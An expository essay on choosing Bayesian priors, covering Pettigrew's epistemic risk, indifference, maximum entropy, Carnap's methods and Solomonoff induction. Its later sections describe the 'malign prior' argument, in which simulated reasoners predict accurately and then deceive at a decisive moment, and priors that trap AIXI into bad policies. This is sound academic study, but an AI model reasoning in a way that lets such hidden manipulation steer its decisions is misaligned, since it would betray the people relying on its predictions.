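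Any coherent prior is therefore permissible for some agent, because the prior's own credences, listed from highest to lowest, can serve as the weights. For sequences of ten prints, equal weights lead to the fixed-odds agent's prior. The frequency learner's prior requires giving 1/11 of the weight to each of the two best of the 1,024 cases, and the switch-expecting agent's prior requires giving 10/11 to the best case alone.

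Pettigrew is inclined to require every weight to be positive, which would rule out credences of 0. He also suspects that some appetites for risk are irrational, such as that of someone who would give up a guaranteed 999,998 for a prize of 1,000,000 in one of three states and nothing in the other two. But he knows of no argument that shows where the limit lies. He concludes that rationality permits many priors because it permits many attitudes to risk.

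The rule can lead an agent to make choices that together pay less in every state than other choices it could have made. Suppose option A pays 0 in the first of two states and 8 in the second, option B pays 8 and 0, and option C pays 3 in both. An agent that uses minimax and is offered A or C, then B or C, chooses C both times and gets 6 in total. Choosing A and then B would have paid 8 in either state. Pettigrew shows that every version of his rule has this problem unless all the weights are equal. He responds by using the rule only once, to choose an entire prior, and then maximizing expected utility. This avoids dominated choices, but it is hard to see why an attitude to risk should matter so much in the first choice and not at all in later ones.

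### Green birds and strange worlds

Schwarz's main target in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality* is the assumption that it makes no difference which states get which penalties. Schwarz calls this "insane", because it gives far-fetched possibilities the same standing as sensible ones. If you are stranded on an island and the first 17 birds you see are green, you should expect the next one to be green. Conditionalization can produce that expectation only if your prior gave more credence to worlds where the pattern continues than to worlds where it breaks off. A cautious agent who spreads credence evenly over the worlds will never expect a green bird more than a blue one. A bolder agent may have a sensible prior, but it may equally well assign the same credences to different worlds and expect a blue bird.

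In the device example, the frequency learner's initial credence is 1/12 in eleven 1s and 1/132 in ten 1s followed by a 0. Consider a new agent that has these two credences swapped but otherwise shares the frequency learner's prior over eleven prints. The weights that permitted the original prior also permit the new one. After ten 1s, the new agent has a credence of 1/12 in another 1, while the frequency learner has 11/12.

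Pettigrew discusses part of this problem using his urn example. There are two possible urns and four possible pairs of draws, so an even spread gives each of the eight combinations a credence of 1/8. Drawing a green ball then doesn't change the agent's credences about the urn or the next ball. The Principal Principle would let the agent learn from the draw, but only if the agent is quite fond of risk. If both urns are equally likely, the prior it requires is permissible only for an agent that gives at least 9/16 of the weight to the best two cases out of eight. If the urns hold eight balls, with either one or seven green, the minimum rises to 49/64. Pettigrew doesn't want people's attitudes to risk to depend on the contents of an urn, so he accepts that it can be rational never to learn from the draws.

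Pettigrew also considers a version of the rule that ranks possible chance functions, instead of states, by the expected penalties they assign. This guarantees that the prior satisfies the Principal Principle. A cautious agent then considers the two urns equally likely, and an agent that gives the better chance function a weight of 0.7 has a credence of 0.7 in one of the two urns. He is unsure which version is right and allows both.

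Schwarz replies that the second version works only because the example includes just two chance functions. The rule doesn't exclude chance functions on which the draws aren't independent. An agent that takes such functions seriously can obey the Principal Principle and still treat a green ball as evidence that most of the balls are purple. Schwarz thinks accuracy arguments can explain why beliefs should fit together, but not why green birds are evidence of more green birds.

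That seems true of every rule so far. A rule that depends only on the sizes of the penalties can't distinguish a prior from a shuffled version of it, because the two have the same penalties in a different order.

Schwarz, in *An alternative model of permissivism about epistemic risk*, starts instead from a range of priors that all give far-fetched possibilities low credence, and uses attitudes to risk only to choose among these. A cautious agent might then have a credence of 0.8 in another green bird, and a bolder one 0.9, but neither would expect a blue one. Each agent's attitude to risk would be reflected in how it measures inaccuracy, and these measures wouldn't be strictly proper. One of his examples is the cube of the distance between 1 and the credence in the true state. With two states, an agent with credence 0.9 in one of them expects a penalty of 0.074 if it keeps that credence and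 0.056 if it lowers it to 0.75. The measure therefore favours caution, but an agent that kept following it would end up with equal credence in both states, which Schwarz thinks is irrational. His proposal gives more sensible results than Pettigrew's because it starts from a sensible range of priors, which accuracy doesn't supply.

Babic (2025), reviewing Pettigrew's *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, objects to treating the prior as a choice. He assumes that people can't choose what to believe. If so, Pettigrew's rule has no choice to guide. Babic prefers to use epistemic risk to evaluate credences an agent already has, measuring the risk of a credence by the spread between its best and worst penalties. A credence of 0.9 in heads is risky because its penalty is 0.01 if the coin lands heads and 0.81 if it doesn't. A credence of 0.5 carries the least risk because its penalty is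 0.25 either way. Babic's objection has less force for an artificial agent whose designer does choose a prior. But the attitude to risk is then the designer's, and two designers with the same information could build agents that draw opposite conclusions from the same data.

### Indifference between what?

The even spread has a much older defence than minimax. The principle of indifference says that an agent with no evidence favouring any possibility over the others should give them all equal credence. It works well for dice, where the possibilities are obvious. Pettigrew imagines his six-year-old godson watching a US election, knowing only that Joe, Donald and Jo are running. The boy could give each candidate a 1/3 chance of winning. Or he could first divide his credence equally between Joe winning and Joe losing, then split the half for Joe losing between Donald and Jo, which gives Joe 1/2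 and the other two 1/4 each.

An agent cannot always choose a prior by using the finest division it can describe, because quantities that vary continuously have no finest division. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes, and an agent knows only that no cube has a side longer than some maximum. If the agent spreads its credence evenly over lengths, its credence that the next cube's side is at most half the maximum is 1/2. A cube with half the maximum side has a quarter of the maximum face area and an eighth of the maximum volume, so an even spread over areas gives 1/4 and an even spread over volumes gives 1/8.

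Each of these priors is coherent, and an agent can adopt any of them, but it can't be indifferent about length, area and volume at once. A program will seem to have no opinion about whichever quantity it uses to store each cube's size, such as length or volume. Its designers may have chosen that quantity for reasons unrelated to belief.

### Jaynes and invariance

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that such puzzles often contain more information than they seem to. In a puzzle from the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, someone draws a random chord of a circle, and we want the probability that it is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that fits inside the circle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the edge, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is random, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. Jaynes pointed out that the puzzle doesn't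 specify the circle's size or exact position, so the answer shouldn't change if the circle is slightly larger or a little to the left. Only 1/2 meets that condition. He and a colleague tested this by throwing straws at a circle on the floor, and the results agreed with 1/2.

The same idea removes the conflict between length and volume. Suppose the agent doesn't know what unit the factory measures in, and so should have the same credences whatever the unit is. It must then give equal credence to equal *ratios*, so that a side between 1 and 2 has the same credence as one between 2 and 4. An agent that does this for lengths also does it for areas and volumes. If the smallest possible side is a hundredth of the largest, its credence that the side is at most half the maximum is

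$$\frac{\ln 50}{\ln 100} \approx 0.85$$

and it gets the same answer by volume.

However, the result depends on the smallest possible size. If that is a millionth of the maximum, the credence is 0.95. If there is no smallest size, the ranges from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2, and so on must all get the same credence, which no countably additive prior can provide. It's also unclear that the argument applies to an agent that knows the maximum, since it then knows something about the scale.

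An invariance requirement sometimes allows several priors. Richard von Mises described a mixture of wine and water that contains at most three times as much of either as of the other. Suppose an agent must assign a probability to there being at most twice as much wine as water. Its answer shouldn't depend on which liquid we name first, so it can't spread its credence evenly over the ratio of wine to water. It can meet this requirement by spreading its credence evenly over the logarithm of that ratio, which gives a probability of 0.82, or over the proportion of wine in the mixture, which gives 0.83. The probabilities are close here, but symmetry doesn't favor either prior.

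Jaynes also applied this method to an unknown chance $x$, such as the device's chance of printing a 1, and got a density proportional to $1/(x(1-x))$. This density rises so steeply near 0 and 1 that its integral is infinite, so it is not a coherent initial prior. If an agent uses it anyway, then after $n$ 1s in $N$ prints its credence that the next print will be a 1 is $n/N$, so if the first print is a 1, the agent becomes certain that the second will be too.

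### Maximum entropy

Jaynes's other proposal was for agents that know a little. Entropy measures how spread out a set of credences is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Under the maximum entropy principle, an agent should adopt the credence function with the highest entropy among those that fit its information. If it has no information, this function gives every possibility equal credence. If it knows only that a die's long-run average is 4.5, rather than the 3.5 of a fair die, its credences in the six faces rise from 0.05 for a one to 0.35 for a six, each about 1.45 times the one before.

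Maximizing entropy is minimax again with a different penalty, the negative logarithm of the credence in the face that comes up. The maximum-entropy credences for the die rise by a constant factor from each face to the next, so their logarithms rise in equal steps. Their expected penalty is therefore the same for every set of chances that gives an average roll of 4.5. Any other credences have a higher expected penalty if the chances equal the maximum-entropy credences, so the maximum-entropy credences have the lowest worst-case expected penalty.

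For continuous quantities, entropy depends on what one measures, so the cube problem comes back. The method can also conflict with conditionalization, as Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony showed in 1971. Suppose an agent gives each face of a die a credence of 1/6, and so gives "one or six" 1/3. It is about to learn the die's long-run average. If the average is 4.5 or, by symmetry, 2.5, its maximum-entropy credence in "one or six" will be 0.40. That credence will be above 1/3 for every average except 3.5. If the agent is sure that the average isn't exactly 3.5, a bookmaker can buy a ticket on "one or six" from it now and sell the ticket back at a profit, whatever the average turns out to be. The agent could avoid this by starting with credences about the average and conditionalizing on them, but maximizing entropy over the six faces doesn't determine those credences.

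### Sequences or frequencies

The principle of indifference produces both the frequency learner and the fixed-odds agent, depending on what it is applied to. For ten prints, the fixed-odds agent assigns equal probability to each of the 1,024 sequences. The frequency learner assigns equal probability to each of the eleven possible totals of 1s, then divides each total's probability equally among the sequences with that total. Only one sequence has ten 1s, while 252 have five, so the frequency learner considers ten 1s 252 times as likely as any particular sequence with five. By its standard, the fixed-odds agent is biased, since that agent considers a total of five 252 times as likely as a total of ten.

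Minimax can't pick out a prior, because the result depends on which credences we score. The fixed-odds agent has the best worst-case score if we score credences in the sequences, but the frequency learner does if we score only credences in the totals.

Rudolf Carnap faced this choice when he tried to build a logic of induction. He rejected equal credence in complete sequences because it blocks learning, and at first favoured equal credence in the totals. He later described a whole range of methods. For a device with two possible digits, an agent that has seen $n$ 1s in $N$ prints gives the next 1 a credence of

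$$\frac{n + \lambda/2}{N + \lambda}$$

The agent predicts as if it had already seen $\lambda$ prints, half of them 1s. The larger $\lambda$ is, the more slowly the agent learns.

| $\lambda$ | Credence in another 1 after ten 1s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.955 |
| 2 (the frequency learner) | 0.917 |
| 20 | 0.667 |
| 1,000 | 0.505 |
| Infinite (the fixed-odds agent) | 0.5 |

A worst-case rule can select a value of $\lambda$ if we apply it to chances instead of sequences. Suppose the agent sees $N$ prints and then states a credence, and its penalty is the squared distance between that credence and the device's true chance of printing a 1. The worst-case expected penalty is lowest when $\lambda = \sqrt{N}$. For ten prints, this minimum is 0.0144, compared with 0.0174 for the frequency learner, though the frequency learner does better if the true chance is close to 0 or 1.

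But this makes the prior depend on how many prints the agent is going to see. Two agents with no evidence would have to start with different credences because one owner plans to press the button ten times and the other a hundred. Under Jason Konek's accuracy-based rule, the prior also depends on the evidence the agent is going to receive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule selects the prior that minimizes the gap between the highest and lowest expected accuracy that different possible chance functions assign to the agent's later credences. Konek aims to make the agent's success depend on its own ability and as little as possible on luck.

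Under all of Carnap's methods, the order of the prints doesn't affect the probability of a sequence. De Finetti called credences with this symmetry *exchangeable*. He proved that an agent with exchangeable credences about an endless sequence has the same credences as someone who thinks the device has a fixed but unknown chance of printing a 1. Exchangeability excludes the switch-expecting agent, which considers ten 1s followed by a 0 far more likely than a 0 followed by ten 1s.

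Treating order as irrelevant also prevents an agent from learning many patterns it might want to learn. If the device alternates between 1 and 0 for a thousand prints, the frequency learner still gives a credence of 1/2 to the next print being 1, because it considers only how many of the prints were 1s. To spot the alternation, an agent must treat order as relevant, and an agent that does so may expect a switch. Whether order matters depends on the device, so an agent that knows nothing about the device can't tell.

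### No free lunch

No learning algorithm beats random guessing when all sequences are equally probable. This result is one of the "no-free-lunch" theorems, which machine-learning researchers associate with David Wolpert.

Suppose two programs each see ten digits, all 0s or 1s, and predict the eleventh. One predicts whichever digit has been more common, or 1 if there is a tie. The other always predicts the opposite. Any sequence of ten digits can be followed by 0 or 1, and each program is right in one of those two cases. Each is therefore right for 1,024 of the 2,048 possible sequences of eleven digits.

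The theorems can sound like a proof that learning is hopeless, but the equal weights are just the fixed-odds agent's prior. Other weights give other results:

| Prior used for the average | Program that predicts the commoner digit | Program that predicts the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-odds agent | 50% right | 50% right |
| Frequency learner | 73% right | 27% right |
| Switch-expecting agent | 7% right | 93% right |

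A designer who thinks the first program is better must consider some sequences more likely than others, perhaps because they are simpler. Giving every sequence the same weight is no more neutral, because it means assuming that earlier prints provide no evidence about the next one.

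## Can a preference for simplicity fix the prior?

A designer who wants a program to learn has to treat some sequences as more likely than others, and the most popular reason for favoring a sequence is that it is simpler. Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer the explanation that assumes least. Applied to priors, it means giving simpler hypotheses more credence. Ray Solomonoff turned this rule into a formula in 1964.

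### Programs as hypotheses

Take a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program if the input begins with the right translating instructions. It reads a string of bits and prints 1s and 0s, which it can't erase. Now choose its input by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The Solomonoff prior's credence in a string $x$ is the chance that the machine's output begins with $x$:

$$P_U(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

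The sum covers every program $p$ that makes the machine $U$ print something beginning with $x$, except programs that only add bits to one already counted. The length of $p$ in bits is $\ell(p)$, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. To predict the next digit, the agent conditionalizes by discarding the programs that have already printed a wrong digit.

Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes this as assuming that the world's description is random, whereas the sceptic about induction assumes that the world's history is random. The choice of machine matters a great deal. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) considers a machine that copies its input to its output. This machine isn't universal, and feeding it random input produces the fixed-odds agent's prior.

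Suppose that only three kinds of program on some machine print ten 1s. (A real universal machine has infinitely many.)

| Program | Length of program | Weight after ten 1s | Chance of another 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 1s forever | 20 bits | $2^{-20}$ | 1 |
| Copy the rest of the input | 12 bits | $2^{-22}$ | 1/2 |
| Print ten 1s, then 0s forever | 35 bits | $2^{-35}$ | 0 |

The copying program is the shortest, but it prints ten 1s only if the next ten input bits are all 1s, which costs it another factor of 1,024. The agent's credence in another 1 is

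$$\frac{2^{-20} + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2^{-22}}{2^{-20} + 2^{-22} + 2^{-35}} \approx 0.90$$

Nearly all its doubt comes from the copying program. The switch-expecting agent's favourite hypothesis now has a credence of about 1 in 41,000, because its program needs 15 more bits than "print 1s forever" to specify the switch. A million is easier to describe than 837,291, so a switch after a million 1s takes fewer bits to specify. A Solomonoff agent therefore gives slightly more credence to a switch at a round number than to one at a neighbouring number.

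### A small failure of coherence

The raw Solomonoff prior isn't coherent. Some programs print ten 1s and then run forever without printing anything else. Their weight counts towards the credence in ten 1s but not towards the credence in either eleventh digit, so the credences in the two continuations add up to less than the credence in ten 1s.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that the betting and accuracy arguments both apply to such a prior. One repair is to scale up the credences in the two continuations until they add up correctly. Another is to count "the sequence ends here" as a third possibility. The coherence theorems therefore constrain this prior, but either repair satisfies them, and they neither support nor rule out the preference for short programs.

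### The error bound

The main result in the prior's favour limits how badly it can predict. Suppose a 20-bit program generates the digits the device prints. That program's weight of $2^{-20}$ is always part of the sum, so the agent's credence in the digits so far never falls below $2^{-20}$. Each time the agent gives the correct next digit a credence of 1/2 or less, its credence in the whole sequence at least halves. That can happen at most 20 times, even if the device runs forever. By contrast, if the device alternates between 1 and 0, the frequency learner never gives the correct next digit a credence above 1/2.

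A similar limit holds when the environment involves chance. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states the inequality behind it: for any machine $T$ with a code $\ell$ bits long, and any string $x$,

$$P_U(x) \geq 2^{-\ell} P_T(x)$$

If the frequency learner's rule takes 100 bits to write down, the Solomonoff agent's total logarithmic penalty never exceeds the frequency learner's by more than 100 bits, whatever the device prints. If some computable rule gives the true chances, the Solomonoff agent's predictions almost certainly converge to them.

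Computability is still an assumption about the world. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that, as far as he knows, nature isn't under the same computational restrictions as statisticians. The Solomonoff prior is itself uncomputable, so nobody can follow its rule. This weakens a possible reply to Schervish, that uncomputable rules can be ignored because nobody could follow them, and that it is enough to do nearly as well as every rule somebody could follow.

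### Which machine?

Each universal machine has a different Solomonoff prior, although supporters often call the prior universal or objective. The standard reply is that any universal machine can run any other's programs after reading a translator. If the translator is $c$ bits long, switching machines lowers a hypothesis's prior probability by at most a factor of $2^c$. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that theorists in this field usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every machine.

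A constant factor can be enormous. With a 100-bit translator, one agent's credence in a string can be $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times another's. The error bound permits only 100 extra bad predictions, but if the device is going to print forty digits, that allows every prediction to be bad.

A short translator doesn't guarantee sensible predictions either. Suppose a new machine reads its first input bit. If the bit is 1, the machine prints ten 1s and then 0s forever, and if it is 0, the machine passes the remaining input to the old one. The new machine is universal, and translating the old machine's programs adds only one bit. With the program lengths in the table, an agent that uses the new machine and has seen ten 1s has a credence of about one in a million that the next print is a 1. It expects the same switch as the earlier switch-expecting agent, even though its prior favors programs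 that are short on its machine. If the eleventh print is a 1, the agent's predictions recover at once, but a designer could have put the switch after a million prints.

Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and someone has observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it. Every emerald observed has been both green and grue, and which of the two words is simpler depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Similarly, which of two programs is simpler depends on the programming language, because the language's designer decides which operations are basic.

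Researchers have looked for a way to single out the natural machines. Markus Müller tried to rate each machine by how easily the others can simulate it, but the calculation has no stable solution. One could require short translators to and from a reference machine, but then somebody has to choose the reference machine. Averaging over machines doesn't help either, because it replaces the choice of machine with a choice of weights. Young gives every universal machine some weight and lets data shift the weights, much as training might, and proves that the resulting class of priors is the same as the class of Solomonoff priors.

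*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on one minimal machine by convention. People could still write programs in their favourite languages by adding an interpreter, and the constants in the theorems would stay small. The convention would also stop two agents from disagreeing because their designers picked different machines. But agents that all agreed on a gruesome machine would get the same benefit.

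### When the machine chooses the behaviour

The choice of machine can permanently impair an agent that acts. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical ideal of such an agent, has a Solomonoff prior over computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected future reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a badly chosen machine can make AIXI behave almost as badly as any agent could.

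Their "dogmatic prior" works like a threat of hell. Choose any computable policy, such as doing nothing. Then add to an ordinary universal prior an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives zero reward forever once it deviates. Give the two parts weights in the ratio of $\varepsilon$ for the ordinary prior to 1 for the threat, and put expected reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Deviating is then worth at most

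$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1 + \varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, that is just under 0.01. If the ordinary prior expects more than 0.01 from obeying, the agent obeys. It also never finds out that the threat is empty, because the two parts of its prior predict the same observations for an agent that obeys. If the policy is to guess a sequence of bits so that only every third guess is right, AIXI will stick to it and score 1/3, while tossing a coin would score 1/2.

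The machine that defines this prior need not be very different from an ordinary one. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, it can run the ordinary machine's programs with a 7-bit translator. The translator that lets the ordinary machine run this machine's programs must include a description of the policy, but that description is short for a policy like "do nothing".

Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an AIXI with a fixed lifetime. It scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before they reach the environment, so the agent expects the same reward whatever it does. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time and program length, from taking any action.

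A pure predictor avoids this problem because it sees the next digit whatever it predicted. AIXI sees only the results of its own actions, like the agent that never pressed the second button. Adding exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for example, mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts for a while as though it were true. But Leike and Hutter point out that an agent that explores enough to succeed in every computable environment has to do things that it expects to lose a great deal of reward or to be extremely dangerous.

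"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" proves that no policy is even weakly dominated over the class of all computable environments. For any policy and any rival, some environment rewards the policy at the point where the two first differ and punishes the rival forever. The requirement to avoid dominated policies therefore does not favor AIXI over an agent that does nothing.

### Neth's dilemma

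A defender of Solomonoff prediction can say that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. Any two Solomonoff priors assign some probability to each other's hypotheses, so the merging theorem applies to them once they are made coherent. Two agents with these priors are then each certain that their predictions will converge.

These priors, however, are uncomputable. To find the credence in ten 1s, an agent would need to know which programs will eventually print them, and there is no general method for determining whether a program that has printed nothing for a million years ever will. A computer can approximate the credence by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that prints the right string. The estimate rises towards the true value, but the computer can't always determine how large the remaining error is.

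Defenders therefore recommend approximations. Neth objects that they can't combine this defence with the appeal to convergence, because computable approximations need not converge with each other. His argument relies on a construction that Hilary Putnam used in 1963 against Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable predictor, the construction generates an infinite binary sequence in which each digit is the one the predictor gave the lower probability (or either one, if there is a tie). This sequence is computable, but the predictor never does better than chance on it.

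The construction can produce 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on against the frequency learner. Another program might predict that sequence correctly almost immediately, but it will fail in the same way on some other computable sequence. Every computable prior gives credence 0 to the sequence constructed against it, and this sequence can differ from one approximation to another. One approximation may therefore give positive credence to a sequence that another gives credence 0, and the merging theorem fails in that case. Neth adds that the first approximation must then give some credence to the two eventually disagreeing almost completely.

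The designer could require every approximation to rule out the same sequences. That might restore convergence, but the approximations would then share an assumption about the world beyond its being computable, and the Solomonoff prior was meant to avoid such assumptions. Another response is to treat the uncomputable prior as the agent's real prior and the approximation as only a tool for calculating it, but Neth doubts that a physical system can have a prior it could never represent or act on. His doubt seems justified for a program, since everything it will ever predict follows from its code and its inputs.

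### Why prefer simplicity at all?

Even an agreed machine and unlimited computing power would not explain why short programs deserve more credence. Simple theories have done well in science, but as David Hume objected, arguing from past success to future success assumes that the future will resemble the past. The record fits equally well with the hypothesis that simple theories will work until tomorrow and then fail. That hypothesis is more complicated, but this counts against it only if we already prefer simplicity.

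Yudkowsky accepts that this defence is circular, and thinks we can only examine our principles by using those same principles. But bad principles can be defended in the same way. If an agent expects whatever has failed so far to succeed next, it can treat the past failures of this principle as evidence that the principle will work next time.

The error bound looks like a better argument, because it is a theorem. But Sterkenburg's version of it holds for any mixture of predictors, whatever their weights. If a hypothesis has weight $w$, the agent's extra logarithmic penalty is at most

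$$-\log_2 w$$

An agent that gives "ten 1s, then 0s" a weight of 1/2 has a bound of one bit if that hypothesis is true. Likewise, simple hypotheses get good bounds under the Solomonoff prior because it gives them large weights. Lang does report that these weights are optimal in the sense that no other prior that a program can approximate from below has a bound that is better by more than a constant. The constant depends on the machine and on the other prior, so this result doesn't rule out a prior that does much better on the hypotheses someone cares about.

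Lang prefers to start from the assumption that a random program computes our world, and to derive the preference for simplicity from it. The derivation is neat, but it needs the coin tosses as well as the computing. If someone had chosen the program in some other way, long ones might be common. (Lang calls the usual Solomonoff weights on hypotheses "ultimately arbitrary" and regards random programs as a useful model, not as an account of where the universe came from.)

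Coherence itself does require a weak preference for simplicity. Because credences in rival hypotheses can't add up to more than 1, an agent that treats every program as a separate hypothesis must give all sufficiently long programs credences below 0.001, or below any other positive number. But coherence doesn't determine how long "sufficiently long" is. An agent could give longer programs higher credences up to a million bits, and only then start to give them lower ones. The switch-expecting agent could easily meet this requirement.

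The remaining option is to treat simplicity as a basic principle that needs no further support. This is defensible, since every argument relies on some unsupported premises. But it adds a premise to the coherence theorems, and its proponents still have to specify which kind of simplicity they mean.

### Could someone else steer the prior?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that the Solomonoff prior may be "malign", meaning that reasoners inside some of its hypotheses could manipulate whoever uses it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a post by Mark Xu, sets out the argument, which begins from the fact that the prior weights a program by its length, regardless of how long it takes to run.

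Suppose someone uses the prior to predict what a person will type next, and something important depends on the prediction. One program that predicts the typing correctly simulates our universe from its beginning and then reads off that person's keystrokes. The laws of physics may take few bits to specify, but locating one keyboard in the universe takes many.

A rival program simulates a different universe with simpler laws, and reads its output from some easily described place there. Intelligent beings evolve in that universe and work out that people elsewhere may be using a Solomonoff prior, and that they can influence those people's predictions by controlling what happens at that place. So they simulate worlds like ours, look for important decisions, and write the correct keystrokes where the program reads. The program doesn't need extra bits to locate the keyboard, because the beings find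 it themselves. Once the prediction matters, they write whatever would get us to act as they wish.

Xu guesses that a program for a universe with such beings in it might take between 10 and 1,000 bytes. He offers 16 bytes as a possible figure, based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a few simple rules. He also guesses that the beings could ignore all but one in a thousand decisions and all but one in a million to one in a billion universes, because only some universes use a machine on which the beings' own universe is simple. At the upper end, the two together give the beings an advantage of about 40 bits. These numbers are very rough. The 16-byte figure comes from the programming language in which the Game of Life is shortest, so it depends on the machine, as everything else here does.

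A program that predicts correctly and then changes its behaviour must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly if the switch is written into it, which is why "ten 1s, then 0s" did so badly in the table. Here the program needs no extra bits for the switch, because the beings decide to deceive us for their own reasons.

Other objections are that the beings might be unable or unwilling to do this. They may have no control over the places that are easiest to describe, such as a cell at the very start of the Game of Life. Xu replies that an honest program also has to specify a place that is hard to describe. Simulating other universes may take more resources than it is worth to them, although some universes might have computing power to spare. Groups of beings that want different things might cancel out each other's influence, unless one group's universe is so much simpler than the rest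 that this group dominates. None of these arguments settles how much weight the manipulators would have, and nobody has calculated it.

The error bound offers limited protection because it doesn't restrict when bad predictions happen. If an honest program takes 1,000 bits, the bound allows up to 1,000 bad predictions. Manipulators could predict perfectly for years, then make a single error on the one decision they care about.

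A designer might penalize slow programs, since growing a civilization takes a long time. Xu thinks this could help, but notes Evan Hubinger's argument that a fast program may find its answers by running a search whose results are untrustworthy. The designer could also use an intricate detail of history to pick the universal machine, so that outsiders would struggle to work out which prior to target.

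Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the post, argues that the danger threatens any sufficiently powerful agent that favours simple explanations, treats its hypotheses as theories of its own observations, and can reason about which universes would simulate it, not only one that uses Solomonoff's formula. Such an agent might conclude that a simulation best explains why it has its particular viewpoint. As a defence, she proposes using hypotheses that describe the world without giving the agent's viewpoint a special place. Another commenter suggested that an AI could hold off on any plan about which its motives conflict. Kosoy answered that an AI that paused at every tiny conflict would never act, and that if it tolerated small ones, the simulation hypothesis would dominate, because it is astronomically more likely from the agent's viewpoint. The commenter granted these points but found it hard to imagine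 being more than 95% confident in any argument of this sort.

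## Is the choice among coherent priors arbitrary?

Caution, symmetry and simplicity each narrow the range of coherent priors, but they depend, respectively, on the choice of a decision rule, a way of dividing up the possibilities, and a universal machine. Coherence doesn't settle those choices either. One could conclude that the starting point is arbitrary, and that disliking the switch-expecting agent's prior is a matter of taste.

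People who call a prior arbitrary may mean only that coherence doesn't determine it, which is true. They may also mean that it is optional, in that an equally rational agent could have had a different prior, or that it is groundless, in that the agent has no reason for it.

A prior that coherence leaves open needn't be optional or groundless. Someone looking at a full fridge can consistently believe that it's empty if she also believes that her eyes are deceiving her, but few people would call that belief optional. An optional choice can also have reasons behind it, since a person with two good job offers may rationally take either and still have reasons for the one she takes. And if exactly one prior were rational but nobody could explain why, people would be rationally required to hold it but unable to give a reason for it.

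Schwarz distinguishes structural norms, which concern how beliefs fit together, from substantive ones, which concern what counts as evidence for what. An agent could be coherent and still treat walking in the rain as evidence that Russia has invaded Mongolia. Coherence is a structural norm, so how much freedom an agent has in choosing among coherent priors depends on whether there are also substantive norms, and how strict they are.

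### How much does rationality permit?

For subjective Bayesians such as de Finetti and Savage, an agent may start from any coherent credences, so all three example agents are rational. Roger White and Richard Feldman defend uniqueness, which implies that at most one of them is rational. Moderate permissivists, including Thomas Kelly, Miriam Schoenfield and Christopher Meacham, take a position in between. A moderate could accept the frequency learner and a somewhat slower learner but reject the switch-expecting agent. The dispute continues, and *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?* (Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield 2023) counts over 80 papers on permissivism since White attacked it in 2005.

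Permissivists usually begin with disagreements among experts. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, borrows Gideon Rosen's example of palaeontologists who have studied the same evidence but disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, though none of them seems irrational. If they all started from the same prior and conditionalized on the same total evidence, they would have the same credences. So if they are all rational conditionalizers, their priors must differ.

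Alvin Goldman objects that two people rarely share *all* their evidence. Jurors hear the same testimony, but each has a lifetime of other experiences that may bear on it. Schoenfield doubts that this explains every case. If the layout of grocery stores in Ohio could be relevant to the dinosaurs, we could not say that a palaeontologist has better evidence about them than a philosopher who has been to more grocery stores.

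She also finds uniqueness implausibly precise. It implies that your evidence supports one exact credence in the claim that there are more than three hundred elephants. It also implies that some exact number of black ravens, perhaps 28, is the fewest that would justify believing that all ravens are black. No general principle of reasoning seems to yield such numbers, so a defender of uniqueness has to accept them as brute facts. (She could say instead that the one rational response is a range of credences, but then the ends of the range would have to be just as exact.)

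Kelly has another argument for permissivism, inspired by William James, which concerns all-or-nothing belief. Suppose a true belief is worth $R$ to you, a false one costs you $W$, and suspending judgement is worth nothing. If $W$ is larger than $R$, believing a claim has the highest expected value when the evidence supports it to a degree of at least

$$\frac{W}{R + W}$$

For a person with $R$ at 1 and $W$ at 2, the threshold is 2/3. For a second person with $R$ at 1 and $W$ at 9, it is 0.9. If the evidence supports a claim to degree 0.8, the first person should believe it and the second should suspend judgement.

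This argument doesn't extend to credences, as the philosopher Sophie Horowitz has pointed out. Under every strictly proper measure, a credence of 0.8 has the best expected score if the evidence supports the claim to degree 0.8. Schwarz thinks the difficulty is more basic than any measure of accuracy. If there is a degree to which the evidence supports a claim, it's hard to see how, by that standard, any other credence could be rational. Permissivists about credences therefore have to deny that evidence has a single degree of support. (Pettigrew does without one, and derives his permissivism from attitudes to risk.)

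### Tossing a coin for a belief

In White's best-known objection, your evidence permits you either to believe a claim or to disbelieve it. You can form your belief by studying the evidence or by taking one of two pills at random. One pill makes you believe the claim and the other makes you disbelieve it. If both beliefs are equally rational, taking a pill seems as good a way to reach the truth as studying the evidence, which is absurd.

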